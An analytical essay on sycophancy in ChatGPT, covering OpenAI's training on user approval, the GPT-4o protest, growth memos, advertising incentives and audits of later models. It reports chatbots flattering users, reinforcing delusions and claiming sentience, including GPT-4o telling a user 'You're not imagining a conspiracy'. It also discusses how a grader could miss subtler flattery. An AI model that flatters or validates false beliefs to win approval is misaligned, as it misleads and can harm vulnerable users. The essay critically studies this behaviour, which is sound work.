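OpenAI had studied its most frequent users before the April update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports joint work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In November 2024, the researchers collected 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest from a random sample of voice mode users. They also used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. In a separate trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days with different versions of the model and different instructions on how to use it.

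In both the usage data and the trial, very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialised less. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral, practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In the trial, people who used the chatbot longer or had been lonelier at the start tended to end up worse off.

The study did not test whether flattery led these people into heavy use that harmed them. The researchers did not vary how much the chatbot flattered. They also did not control how long each person used it, so loneliness or distress may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it, or something else, such as a recent break-up, may have caused both. Even proof that heavy use harms people would not show that flattery makes them heavy users. The trial was also poorly suited to finding that link because, as Hill and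 Valentino-DeVries report, the researchers recruited people to use ChatGPT daily.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) more directly addresses the link between what a chatbot says and how long people keep talking to it. It covers people whose conversations had drawn them into delusions, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

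The last of these is an extreme form of flattery. But a person already deep in a delusion may both prompt such messages and keep talking, so the pattern doesn't establish that the messages prolonged the conversation. These users are also far from typical. They do show that the few people whom flattery harms most can be among the most engaged, and so would look like satisfied customers in a usage report.

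Talking to a companion chatbot does not necessarily become a habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot and others to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had kept using the chatbot after the study, and 6 of them were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing, and 26 of them were still playing. This is one of the few experiments to track what people did after the payments and instructions stopped, though it relied on their own reports. It is a reason not to assume that people will keep returning to a warm chatbot, but it provides little evidence about sycophancy because it tested companionship rather than flattery.

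### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older model from the menu. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. They campaigned online under the slogan "#keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

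The protest is good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o highly. They had used it for months, so novelty cannot explain their attachment. It is weaker evidence that they wanted flattery, because GPT-5 also differed in ability and tone, and OpenAI had taken away the choice of model. In the 2024 survey, Phang and colleagues had found that users seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and that heavy users reported slightly more distress about them. Any replacement might therefore have upset some of the same people. The protesters were also not asking for HH, the version OpenAI rolled back in April.

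In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Taken at face value, this figure suggests that the campaign represented very few people, and that OpenAI could retire the model and lose almost no engagement.

The figure understates the demand, though. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, but OpenAI included them in the total when it calculated the share of users who remained. If 5% to 10% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 1% to 2% of those who had the choice. Paying users also had to select the older model, and many people never change a default. By then they could also ask newer models for a "friendly" personality, so someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth could get it from another model.

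Even a true share of 2% would be small, but it would show only how many people preferred an ageing model to its successors, not how many return more often when a chatbot flatters them. A user could have enjoyed the flattery of April 2025, visited slightly less often after it stopped, and never thought of choosing GPT-4o from a menu. Detecting that drop would require a comparison of usage before and after the change, or a long trial with both models, and OpenAI has published neither.

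OpenAI's managers had usage data, and by October 2025 they were worried. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The goal in a linked memo was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. This is the strongest public sign that OpenAI thought less validation had made ChatGPT less appealing. Turley also wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever, so rival products may explain part of the problem. "Not connecting" could also mean that users missed the chatbot's warmth, which OpenAI could restore without having it tell them they were right.

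## Whether OpenAI stopped training on user approval

OpenAI has never said that it stopped training its models on user approval, though it has said several times that it changed how it uses feedback. In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning feedback from users' behaviour.

He wrote this in an internal memo. Three Wall Street Journal reporters, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), obtained details of it and connected the instruction to how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Their sources on the training were unnamed people who had worked on the models. Low (2025) reprints their report at greater length in a blog post, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

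### Local user preference optimization

If those people are right, user approval shaped GPT-4o long before the April update. ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same prompt millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what the reporters call a "distillation" of these choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

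The millions a day figure is the number of comparisons users saw. The reporters don't say how many of these were used in training or how OpenAI turned them into a training signal, though it presumably trained a preference model on users' choices.

Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, it did far better than staff had expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default in May 2024 and went to the top of the leaderboard with a record score.

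That contrast doesn't prove that voters were rewarding flattery. Science tests would also miss clearer writing or a better sense of what the user was asking. The trouble is that a vote records only which answer won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a new version beats an old one is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + m))

where u is its advantage in usefulness and m its advantage in pleasing manner. With invented numbers, a version with u = 0.2 and m = 0 wins 55% of the time. So does a version with u = −0.1 and m = 0.3, which is slightly less useful than the model it replaces and a good deal more agreeable. OpenAI's own "win rate", an internal figure from similar side-by-side tests, would have had the same blind spot.

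According to Low's reprint, GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The reporters do not say when the staff gave these warnings or who received them. It is also unclear whether the staff had flattery in mind. One person who worked on the model described a more general danger, that a model trained to share users' preferences gives an algorithm a score to "max out".

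Another told the reporters that the approach had produced a "wow" bump in engagement, which OpenAI tracked on internal dashboards of daily active users. This is a stronger claim than anything OpenAI has published about return visits, and it suggests that OpenAI would lose engagement if it gave up user signals. But it is one unnamed person's recollection and doesn't include a number. The person also credited training on user signals in general, which may have improved ChatGPT in ways unrelated to flattery.

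### What was new in April

OpenAI did not mention LUPO in its public explanation of the April update. On 2 May it said it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal, and it mentioned side-by-side preferences only as something it measured in A/B tests. Several critics concluded that OpenAI had not rewarded models for user approval before HH, the version it withdrew.

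The Journal's report suggests instead that HH added a second approval reward to an existing one, if GPT-4o had been learning from head-to-head comparisons since before its launch. This would also explain why OpenAI said on 29 April that user signals were a normal part of training, then called the thumbs signal new three days later.

OpenAI's account could therefore be accurate but incomplete. The company was explaining why HH flattered users more than GG, the March version, and a method used to train both would not explain the difference. But omitting LUPO made the rollback look more complete than it was. Engineers had kept using these signals in updates after the launch, so the model OpenAI went back to, GG, had very probably also been trained on what users liked. That fits Altman's complaint that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

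Head-to-head choices may even have fed into the "primary reward signal" that OpenAI says had kept sycophancy in check, though OpenAI has never identified that signal. If they did, the April failure was partly an imbalance between two measures of approval, and restoring the old balance would do little about the flattery GPT-4o already showed before the update.

Training on thumbs ratings may not encourage flattery to the same degree as training on comparisons between answers. A person who clicks thumbs-up has seen only one answer and may never learn that it repeated their mistake, while in a comparison the other answer may correct it. But comparisons can also favor flattery, because an honest verdict on someone's poem can look cold next to a glowing one. OpenAI has enough data to measure both effects but has not published measurements of either.

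### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI declared two "code oranges" in 2025, for nearly opposite reasons. In the spring one, according to Low's reprint, OpenAI put more resources into understanding and fixing sycophancy. In October, executives declared the second and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Google had released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5's lukewarm launch, and its Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store.

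This was Nick Turley's Code Orange. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it came with a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year, or about 0.5% a week over the roughly ten weeks that remained. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from 500 million in late April to 800 million by November, an average of at least 1.5% a week. Daily and weekly users are different counts, but the gap suggests either that growth had slowed a great deal or that Turley wanted 5% on top of what the company already expected. The reporters mention no method for reaching the goal. Staff could have pursued it with faster answers or better images, without changing the chatbot's manner.

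Altman sent his memo on Monday 1 December, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, which had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms through its own sources that he declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Side projects such as the video generator Sora were to stop for eight weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists shopping and health agents, the personal assistant Pulse and advertising among the projects Altman put off.

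Altman set better use of user signals as the company's top priority and gave an example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Schechner and colleagues took this as an order to use more of a controversial source of training data. They added that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, went further and wrote that OpenAI was increasing its reliance on user feedback even if its models became more sycophantic.

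The published words of the memo don't support Tangermann's version. "Better use" of user signals could mean giving them more weight, cleaning them up, or using them to find answers that failed. The LM Arena example is harder to defend, because OpenAI had promised in April to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and an LM Arena vote measures which of two answers a visitor prefers within moments of reading them. In the Meta team's data, users of Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for the same leaderboard, clearly preferred agreement when their moral or interpersonal claims were wrong. A company can climb the leaderboard by building a better model, but it can also climb by building one that sides with users on these questions, where HH did its damage.

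Such alarms were not unusual at OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, says the company declares a code red whenever it wants a "focusing effort" on one topic. But this time more money than usual was at stake. According to Low's reprint, OpenAI had committed up to $1.4 trillion to data centres and chips, and might be unable to pay if rivals kept gaining ground.

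Under the same pressure, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its launch, due that week. Nothing in the report suggests that these employees were worried about flattery, so this didn't break OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour. But it shows the kind of deadline under which managers would have to keep that promise. Altman planned to end the code red after another model in January, with better images, more speed and a better personality.

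### OpenAI's account of its aims

OpenAI gave its fullest statement of what it wants from users' attention in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August between the rollback and the autumn alarms. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help people weigh up a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it, and that this change was coming soon.

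These measures count in OpenAI's favour. A company that wanted only the longest possible conversations would not interrupt them, and a chatbot that refuses to take sides in a relationship gives up one of the easiest ways to please. But according to the same post, OpenAI also tracks how many people come back each day, week or month, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, repeated this reasoning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in November, when the company was calling its aim "healthy engagement". Someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes every evening to be told they were right about their sister adds almost nothing to time spent, but still counts as a user who returns every day.

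The August post also contains the plainest public statement of the view that OpenAI's interests don't conflict with its users'. "Our goals are aligned with yours," OpenAI wrote, because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to stay subscribed. The argument depends on people being able to tell help from flattery before they decide to pay. It also depends on OpenAI earning its money from subscriptions, which became less true within a year.

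On training itself, the company's statements are short.

| Date | What OpenAI said about user feedback | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | It was revising how it collects and uses feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily | How it would measure satisfaction over the long term |
| 2 May 2025 | Thumbs data is often useful, but can favour agreeable answers | Whether thumbs data would remain a reward signal |
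| 4 August 2025 | It had "changed how we use feedback" and was still improving its long-term measures | What it had changed |
| December 2025 | It had adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful in later models | Which kinds of feedback, and how powerful they now were |

The December statement, which appears in Low's reprint, is the most informative of the four because it describes a limit, which implies that user feedback was still part of post-training. A spokeswoman similarly told the reporters that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

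Limiting the thumbs signal could be an effective remedy. In the worked example with invented scores, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.25 removed most of the flattery, and dropping the signal altogether removed little more. But after one team lowers the weight in response to a scandal, another can raise it when growth slows, and people outside the company would not see the change.

### Personality settings and personalisation

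By mid-October 2025, Altman was ready to accommodate users who found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o. He wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which Hill and Valentino-DeVries took to mean that ChatGPT could be a friend again. By late November, customers could choose ChatGPT's personality, with options including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these might affect users' well-being.

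A menu of personalities fulfills one of the promises OpenAI made on 29 April. It also changes who is responsible for the chatbot's manner. OpenAI imposed HH on everyone, including people who had never asked for compliments, whereas the menu lets users ask for warmth by picking "friendly" or for the opposite of HH by picking "candid". If OpenAI makes ChatGPT tell people when they are wrong, whichever personality they pick, the menu separates warmth from sycophancy better than a single default could. Otherwise, the people most attached to validation can select it. Personality choices also give OpenAI a new kind of user signal, and it hasn't disclosed whether it trains on them.

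Personalisation gives a model more information it can use to tell people what they want to hear. Altman asked for more personalisation in his December memo, and Gizmodo reports that Turley wrote on X the same day that the company wanted ChatGPT to "feel even more intuitive and personal". The largest step came in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant, a new default model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* says the model draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Paying users on the web got this first.

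The Meta team found that even a one-paragraph profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement, and a mailbox contains far more information about the user. But it may also contain facts that contradict the user's version of a quarrel, so access to it could increase or reduce sycophancy. Nobody has published a test of the effect on this model.

Other changes in the same update work against engagement for its own sake. GPT-5.5 Instant uses fewer gratuitous emojis and leaves out unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. Critics of A/B testing had cited such questions as an example of what selecting models for retention would produce. A control called "memory sources" also lets people see some of the context behind a personalised answer and correct or delete outdated memories. Mikhail Parakhin's team at Microsoft was less open and hid its model's profiles of users.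 However, seeing that ChatGPT remembered an argument with a colleague would not show a user whether that memory had led it to soften its answer.

### Advertising

In December, Altman postponed work on advertising, among other projects. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company would start testing ads and set out principles for them. In a personal blog post, Reece (2026) quoted several, including that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". He doubted that OpenAI would keep to the last one, because a company that makes money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them.

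His doubt rests on a simple change in what a free user is worth. Let a be the advertising income from one more conversation and c the cost of the computing it needs. OpenAI's gain from that conversation is

gain = a − c

Without ads, each extra conversation with someone who doesn't pay loses money unless it makes that person more likely to subscribe. With ads, OpenAI profits from an extra conversation if the ad revenue (a) exceeds the cost of serving it (c). OpenAI can keep its promise about time spent and still benefit when people return more often.

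OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported by 26 March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that the company was preparing to expand beyond the United States. Like the April 2025 A/B test, however, a pilot a few weeks long cannot show whether trust erodes slowly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion. In October the company added a visual ad format and more tools for measuring what ads achieve, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). On 21 October it extended ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports a weekly audience of more than 1.2 billion people and over 100,000 advertisers so far.

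In August, $1 billion a year in ad revenue came to less than a dollar for each of the billion or more people using ChatGPT every week. That average understates what an ad-supported user brings in, because many users saw no ads. Even so, turning one free user into a subscriber was worth far more than keeping many free users talking, since Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year. That may change. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) links the expansion to a possible stock-market flotation and notes that ads appear only on the Free and Go plans.

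It isn't obvious that advertisers would pay for flattery. OpenAI sells them access to people with a clear goal, such as choosing software or planning a renovation, and a person who wants to hear that their ex was to blame is a poor prospect for such ads. The more direct risk is that people would find ads more persuasive in a chatbot that had won their trust by agreeing with them. Advertising does weaken the August 2025 reasoning, though, because OpenAI now earns some money from people who return often but never decide that ChatGPT is worth paying for.

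### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has published no reward weights for any ChatGPT model, so it is unknown whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, whether LUPO continued under that name or another, and whether OpenAI gave user signals more weight in the models released after the code red than in earlier ones. The memo shows what Altman asked for, but engineers may have done something different.

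Companies can also use feedback without rewarding flattery. According to Axios, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Those users were pointing out where ChatGPT had been wrong, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding it for agreeing with them.

OpenAI could also correct comparisons for flattery before training on them. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so engineers could subtract 0.4 from the score of every flattering answer. But this depends on recognising flattery. If a detector missed half of the flattering answers, those would keep their advantage, and training would favour the kinds of flattery that are hardest to detect. OpenAI has not said whether it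 does anything like this.

The newest information is about tests of the models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026 on a new OpenAI evaluation, which more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped to shape. The evaluation covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress as well as crises, and it gives OpenAI a standard of good advice that doesn't depend on whether the user liked the answer. Good results on it would not show what OpenAI rewards in training, because a model trained on user approval may flatter very little if other training signals are strong enough. Flattery can also come from the example answers a model learns to imitate, even if it was trained without thumbs-up ratings.

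## Whether later ChatGPT models flatter less

OpenAI keeps what it rewards in training private, but anyone can test how its models answer. OpenAI and outside researchers both found that open flattery fell a good deal when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The outside researchers also found that GPT-5 contradicted users only a little more than GPT-4o had. The trend in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI has kept testing how its newer models treat people in distress, but those tests cover breaches of safety policy, which don't include ordinary flattery such as overpraising a business plan.

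### What became of the promises

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy at least once. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on safety tests released with GPT-5 on 7 August, includes sycophancy scores from a fixed set of prompts and from early A/B tests with real users. The A/B measurement fixes a fault in the April 2025 test of HH, the version OpenAI later withdrew. That test had no good measure of flattery. For GPT-5, OpenAI sampled answers at random and estimated how many were sycophantic, so if a candidate model won users over with flattery, the results would show signs of it.

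OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour is harder to check. By September 2026 the company had alignment evaluations that could hold a model back even from internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists them among the controls on a model that has dangerous hacking skills and might act without permission. Acting without permission is also a behaviour problem, but a very different one from flattery.

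OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the new default models launched in August 2026, reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test of conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI had also given good results from live use more weight than a warning. The two cases are not entirely alike, since the 2026 experiments checked for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction, and the offline test was deliberately difficult. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and an online experiment can easily miss a change in something rare.

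OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Partners are not the same as ordinary users who volunteer, so this doesn't fulfil OpenAI's promise of an opt-in "alpha" phase, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise either.

OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. The August 2026 card covers an incremental update and lists several declines, so it discloses far more than the single tweet of March 2025. The card also includes a warning that two models now share the name GPT-5.6 Sol, one in ChatGPT's everyday chats and an older one in the coding tool Codex. OpenAI was slower in autumn 2025. It launched a new version of the default GPT-5 model on 3 October, but the safety comparison with the 15 August version is dated 27 October. Willison, who follows such documents closely,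 at first missed it.

That comparison is also the best evidence that personal advice became a larger part of safety work. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental-health experts about how ChatGPT should recognise distress and point people towards help. It introduced two tests, one for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both part of its standard safety review before deployment.

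| Promise of 2 May 2025 | Verdict | Document and what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy evaluations before launch | Kept for GPT-5, not verifiable for later models | OpenAI, GPT-5 card: offline and live scores |
| Behaviour as a reason to block a launch | Not verifiable for flattery | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card: blocking evaluations, but for unauthorised actions |
| Opt-in alpha phase in some cases | Not verifiable | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card: early access for nearly 200 partners |
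| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Partly kept | OpenAI, August 2026 card: an incremental update with its declines listed; the October 2025 comparison came weeks after launch |
| Better offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | OpenAI, GPT-5 card: a sycophancy measure in both |
| More weight for spot checks and interactive testing | Not verifiable | No public document could show how managers weigh them |
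| Better measurement of how far models follow the Model Spec | Partly kept | OpenAI, August 2026 card: new tests based on its standards for teenagers |
| Personal advice as a larger part of safety work | Kept, mainly for serious distress | OpenAI, GPT-5.1 addendum: two new tests in the standard review |

### How OpenAI scored GPT-5

To train GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of those people have with ChatGPT, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal, presumably so that flattering answers received less reward. This goes further than the new system prompt of April 2025, since OpenAI acknowledges that prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

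To check the result, the company gave its models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast GPT-5 model that answers most questions scored 0.052, and the slower one that reasons before answering scored 0.040. The reductions are

1 − 0.052/0.145 ≈ 64%

1 − 0.040/0.145 ≈ 72%

In early A/B tests, GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. These drops are close to those in OpenAI's offline tests, so it is less likely that GPT-5 improved only on the kind of prompt those tests use.

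The comparison was with GPT-4o as it stood in the summer of 2025, months after the rollback. The figures therefore show a large improvement on the model OpenAI had kept, but they don't measure how much better GPT-5 was than HH. OpenAI would not have needed to make that improvement if it only wanted the scandal to end.

But the figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't explain the scale, so 0.145 could be the share of answers that counted as sycophantic or an average severity grade. It reports the live results as relative changes, so a 69% drop would leave about 1.5% of answers sycophantic if GPT-4o flattered in 5% of them, and about 6% if it flattered in 20%. OpenAI also doesn't say who or what graded the answers for sycophancy. For factual errors, it used a language model and reported that the model agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time, but the section on sycophancy mentions no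 such check.

A larger problem is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score and then judged it by one. If the grader was the same or similar in both, it would have missed the same kinds of flattery each time, and the score could overstate the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of GPT-4o's answers are openly flattering and 4% subtly so, and that the grader catches all of the open flattery but only a quarter of the subtle kind. The measured rate is then 8 + 1 = 9%. If training cuts open flattery to 1.5% while subtle flattery rises to 5%, the measured rate falls to 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75%, a drop of 69%, while the true rate falls from 12% to 6.5%, a drop of only 46%.

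If obvious flattery fell while subtler kinds survived, that would still be an improvement, and it is what the incentive reading predicts. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out. Finding out would require people who had no part in the training to read the conversations.

### An audit of the chat interface

Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, which lets software send requests directly to a model, because they can automate the tests. People who use ChatGPT do so through a website or app, which may add its own system prompt, filters and memory. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

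Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, symptoms of psychosis or mania, or pseudo-scientific ideas. Kimi K2, an openly available model, then played the user for 20 turns. Testing each opening message on two models through two interfaces produced 56 conversations and 1,120 responses. For the ChatGPT website, one of the two interfaces, research assistants copied in every message by hand.

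Two assistants graded each response, and GPT-5 graded it separately. They looked for four good behaviours (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject to something safer, and suggesting outside help) and four bad ones (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, and harmful advice). Sycophancy here meant mainly overt praise. Graders gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and the main measure was

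mean intensity = sum of strengths / number of responses

On the website, GPT-4o's intensity for the bad behaviours was three times GPT-5's. This supports OpenAI's claim of a large drop, from people outside the company and on the product that the public uses. The good behaviours hardly increased, however. GPT-5 averaged nearly one unit of sycophancy per response and was still more likely to praise the user than to push back. (Because strength counts, one unit per response could mean mild praise every time or very strong praise every third time.)

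In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, then a fake official denial of it. It told the user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy". GPT-5 did better overall but could be credulous. After GPT-5 urged a simulated user to seek help, the user claimed to have called a crisis line, then to be in an ambulance, then in hospital, though they were apparently still typing to GPT-5. It responded positively throughout.

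The sample was small, and some conversations went much worse than others. GPT-5's average intensity for escalation was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across the 14 conversations. An approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 0.44 / √14 ≈ 0.23

so the true average could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5. The two human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours. If both were equally reliable, the reliability of their average would be 2 × 0.41 / (1 + 0.41), or about 0.58, where 1 means no noise. That is poor for judging one response but much less of a problem for an average over 280.

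This kind of noise doesn't favour either model, but the assistants' expectations might, since they pasted the messages in themselves and must have known which model they were grading. GPT-5, used as a grader, reached the same main conclusions, though it was partly judging its own answers. Neither check is as independent as one would like, but given the size of the gap, their agreement is still somewhat reassuring.

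### The same model in two places and two months

GPT-4o's bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where the model suggested outside help 40 times more often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. Kirgis and colleagues had assumed that the underlying models were identical, because OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

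The measured improvement therefore depends on the interface. If GPT-5's intensity of bad behaviour on the website is set at 1, GPT-4o's was about 3 on the website and nearly 6 through the API, and GPT-5's was below 1 through the API. A researcher who used only the API would have measured an improvement of roughly sixfold or more, while ChatGPT's users got about a threefold one.

The test date mattered even more. The audit borrowed its method from SpiralBench, a benchmark that had tested both models through the API in August 2025. On the same 14 prompts, GPT-4o gave similar results in August and October. GPT-5's bad behaviours outweighed its good ones about ten to one in August, but by October the good outweighed the bad by a similar margin. GPT-5 graded both sets of results, so a change of grader can't explain the reversal.

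OpenAI's update of 3 October can probably explain the reversal. It was meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, which featured heavily in the audit's prompts. The reversal suggests that the update had a large effect, and that OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-5 described a model that was no longer the default two months later. A later update could undo the improvement just as quickly. Claims about whether "GPT-5" is sycophantic need to include the month and the interface.

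### The tests of 2026

OpenAI's later cards report results from newer versions of the October tests. In early versions, the model answered at a fixed point in a conversation. In the newer ones, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes and tries to get it to violate OpenAI's policies on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with those policies.

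| Model | Compared with | Result by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 default, October 2025 | Version of 15 August | 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-5 of October | Worse on mental health and emotional reliance, though still well ahead of August |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Largely comparable; a decline on emotional reliance was not statistically significant |
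| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Largely comparable, but significantly worse on self-harm |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on all three |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Their GPT-5.6 counterparts | No significant differences |

These results are relevant to the worst of what HH did, such as endorsing a decision to stop taking medication, but much less relevant to praise. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's results and noted that the tests only measure whether the model broke a policy. A reply that tells someone they were entirely right to shout at their sister may not break any policy. In 2025 these tests belonged to a family that OpenAI called "Production Benchmarks". Willison complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what those benchmarks contain beyond the category names.

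A high compliance rate per message can also leave a lot of room for trouble in a long conversation. If 98% of messages comply and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 messages is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

In practice, failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that figure but make those conversations worse. OpenAI's prompts are also much harder than ordinary ones, so such percentages don't describe a typical chat.

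Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline, because each drop may be too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains an example from a different area. The share of safe responses to difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors was 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, then 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0% for its successors. OpenAI describes the last model as comparable to its predecessor, which is true of that step, but the total fall is more than 11 points. The test leaves out further protections that OpenAI applies in ChatGPT. Performance on emotional reliance could decline in the same way, since GPT-5.5 Instant had already slipped by a statistically insignificant amount before OpenAI used its June version as the next baseline.

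The sycophancy score from the GPT-5 card would be the obvious way to check whether flattery has returned, but it doesn't appear in the safety, health or hallucination sections of the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant or the August 2026 models. Sycophancy also isn't among the seven points that OpenAI called the most important things to know about the safety of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI never promised to publish every result, so it may well still run the test. But it published the score when it had a large improvement to report, and without later scores, readers can't use the test to tell whether that improvement lasted.

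### Why results disagree

Tests of sycophancy can measure different things. Kirgis and colleagues counted overt praise and recorded support for delusions separately. OpenAI's 2025 score relied on an unnamed grader's interpretation of sycophancy. Academic tests often measure whether a model will give up a correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement can change largely independently, so a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another even if both are accurate.

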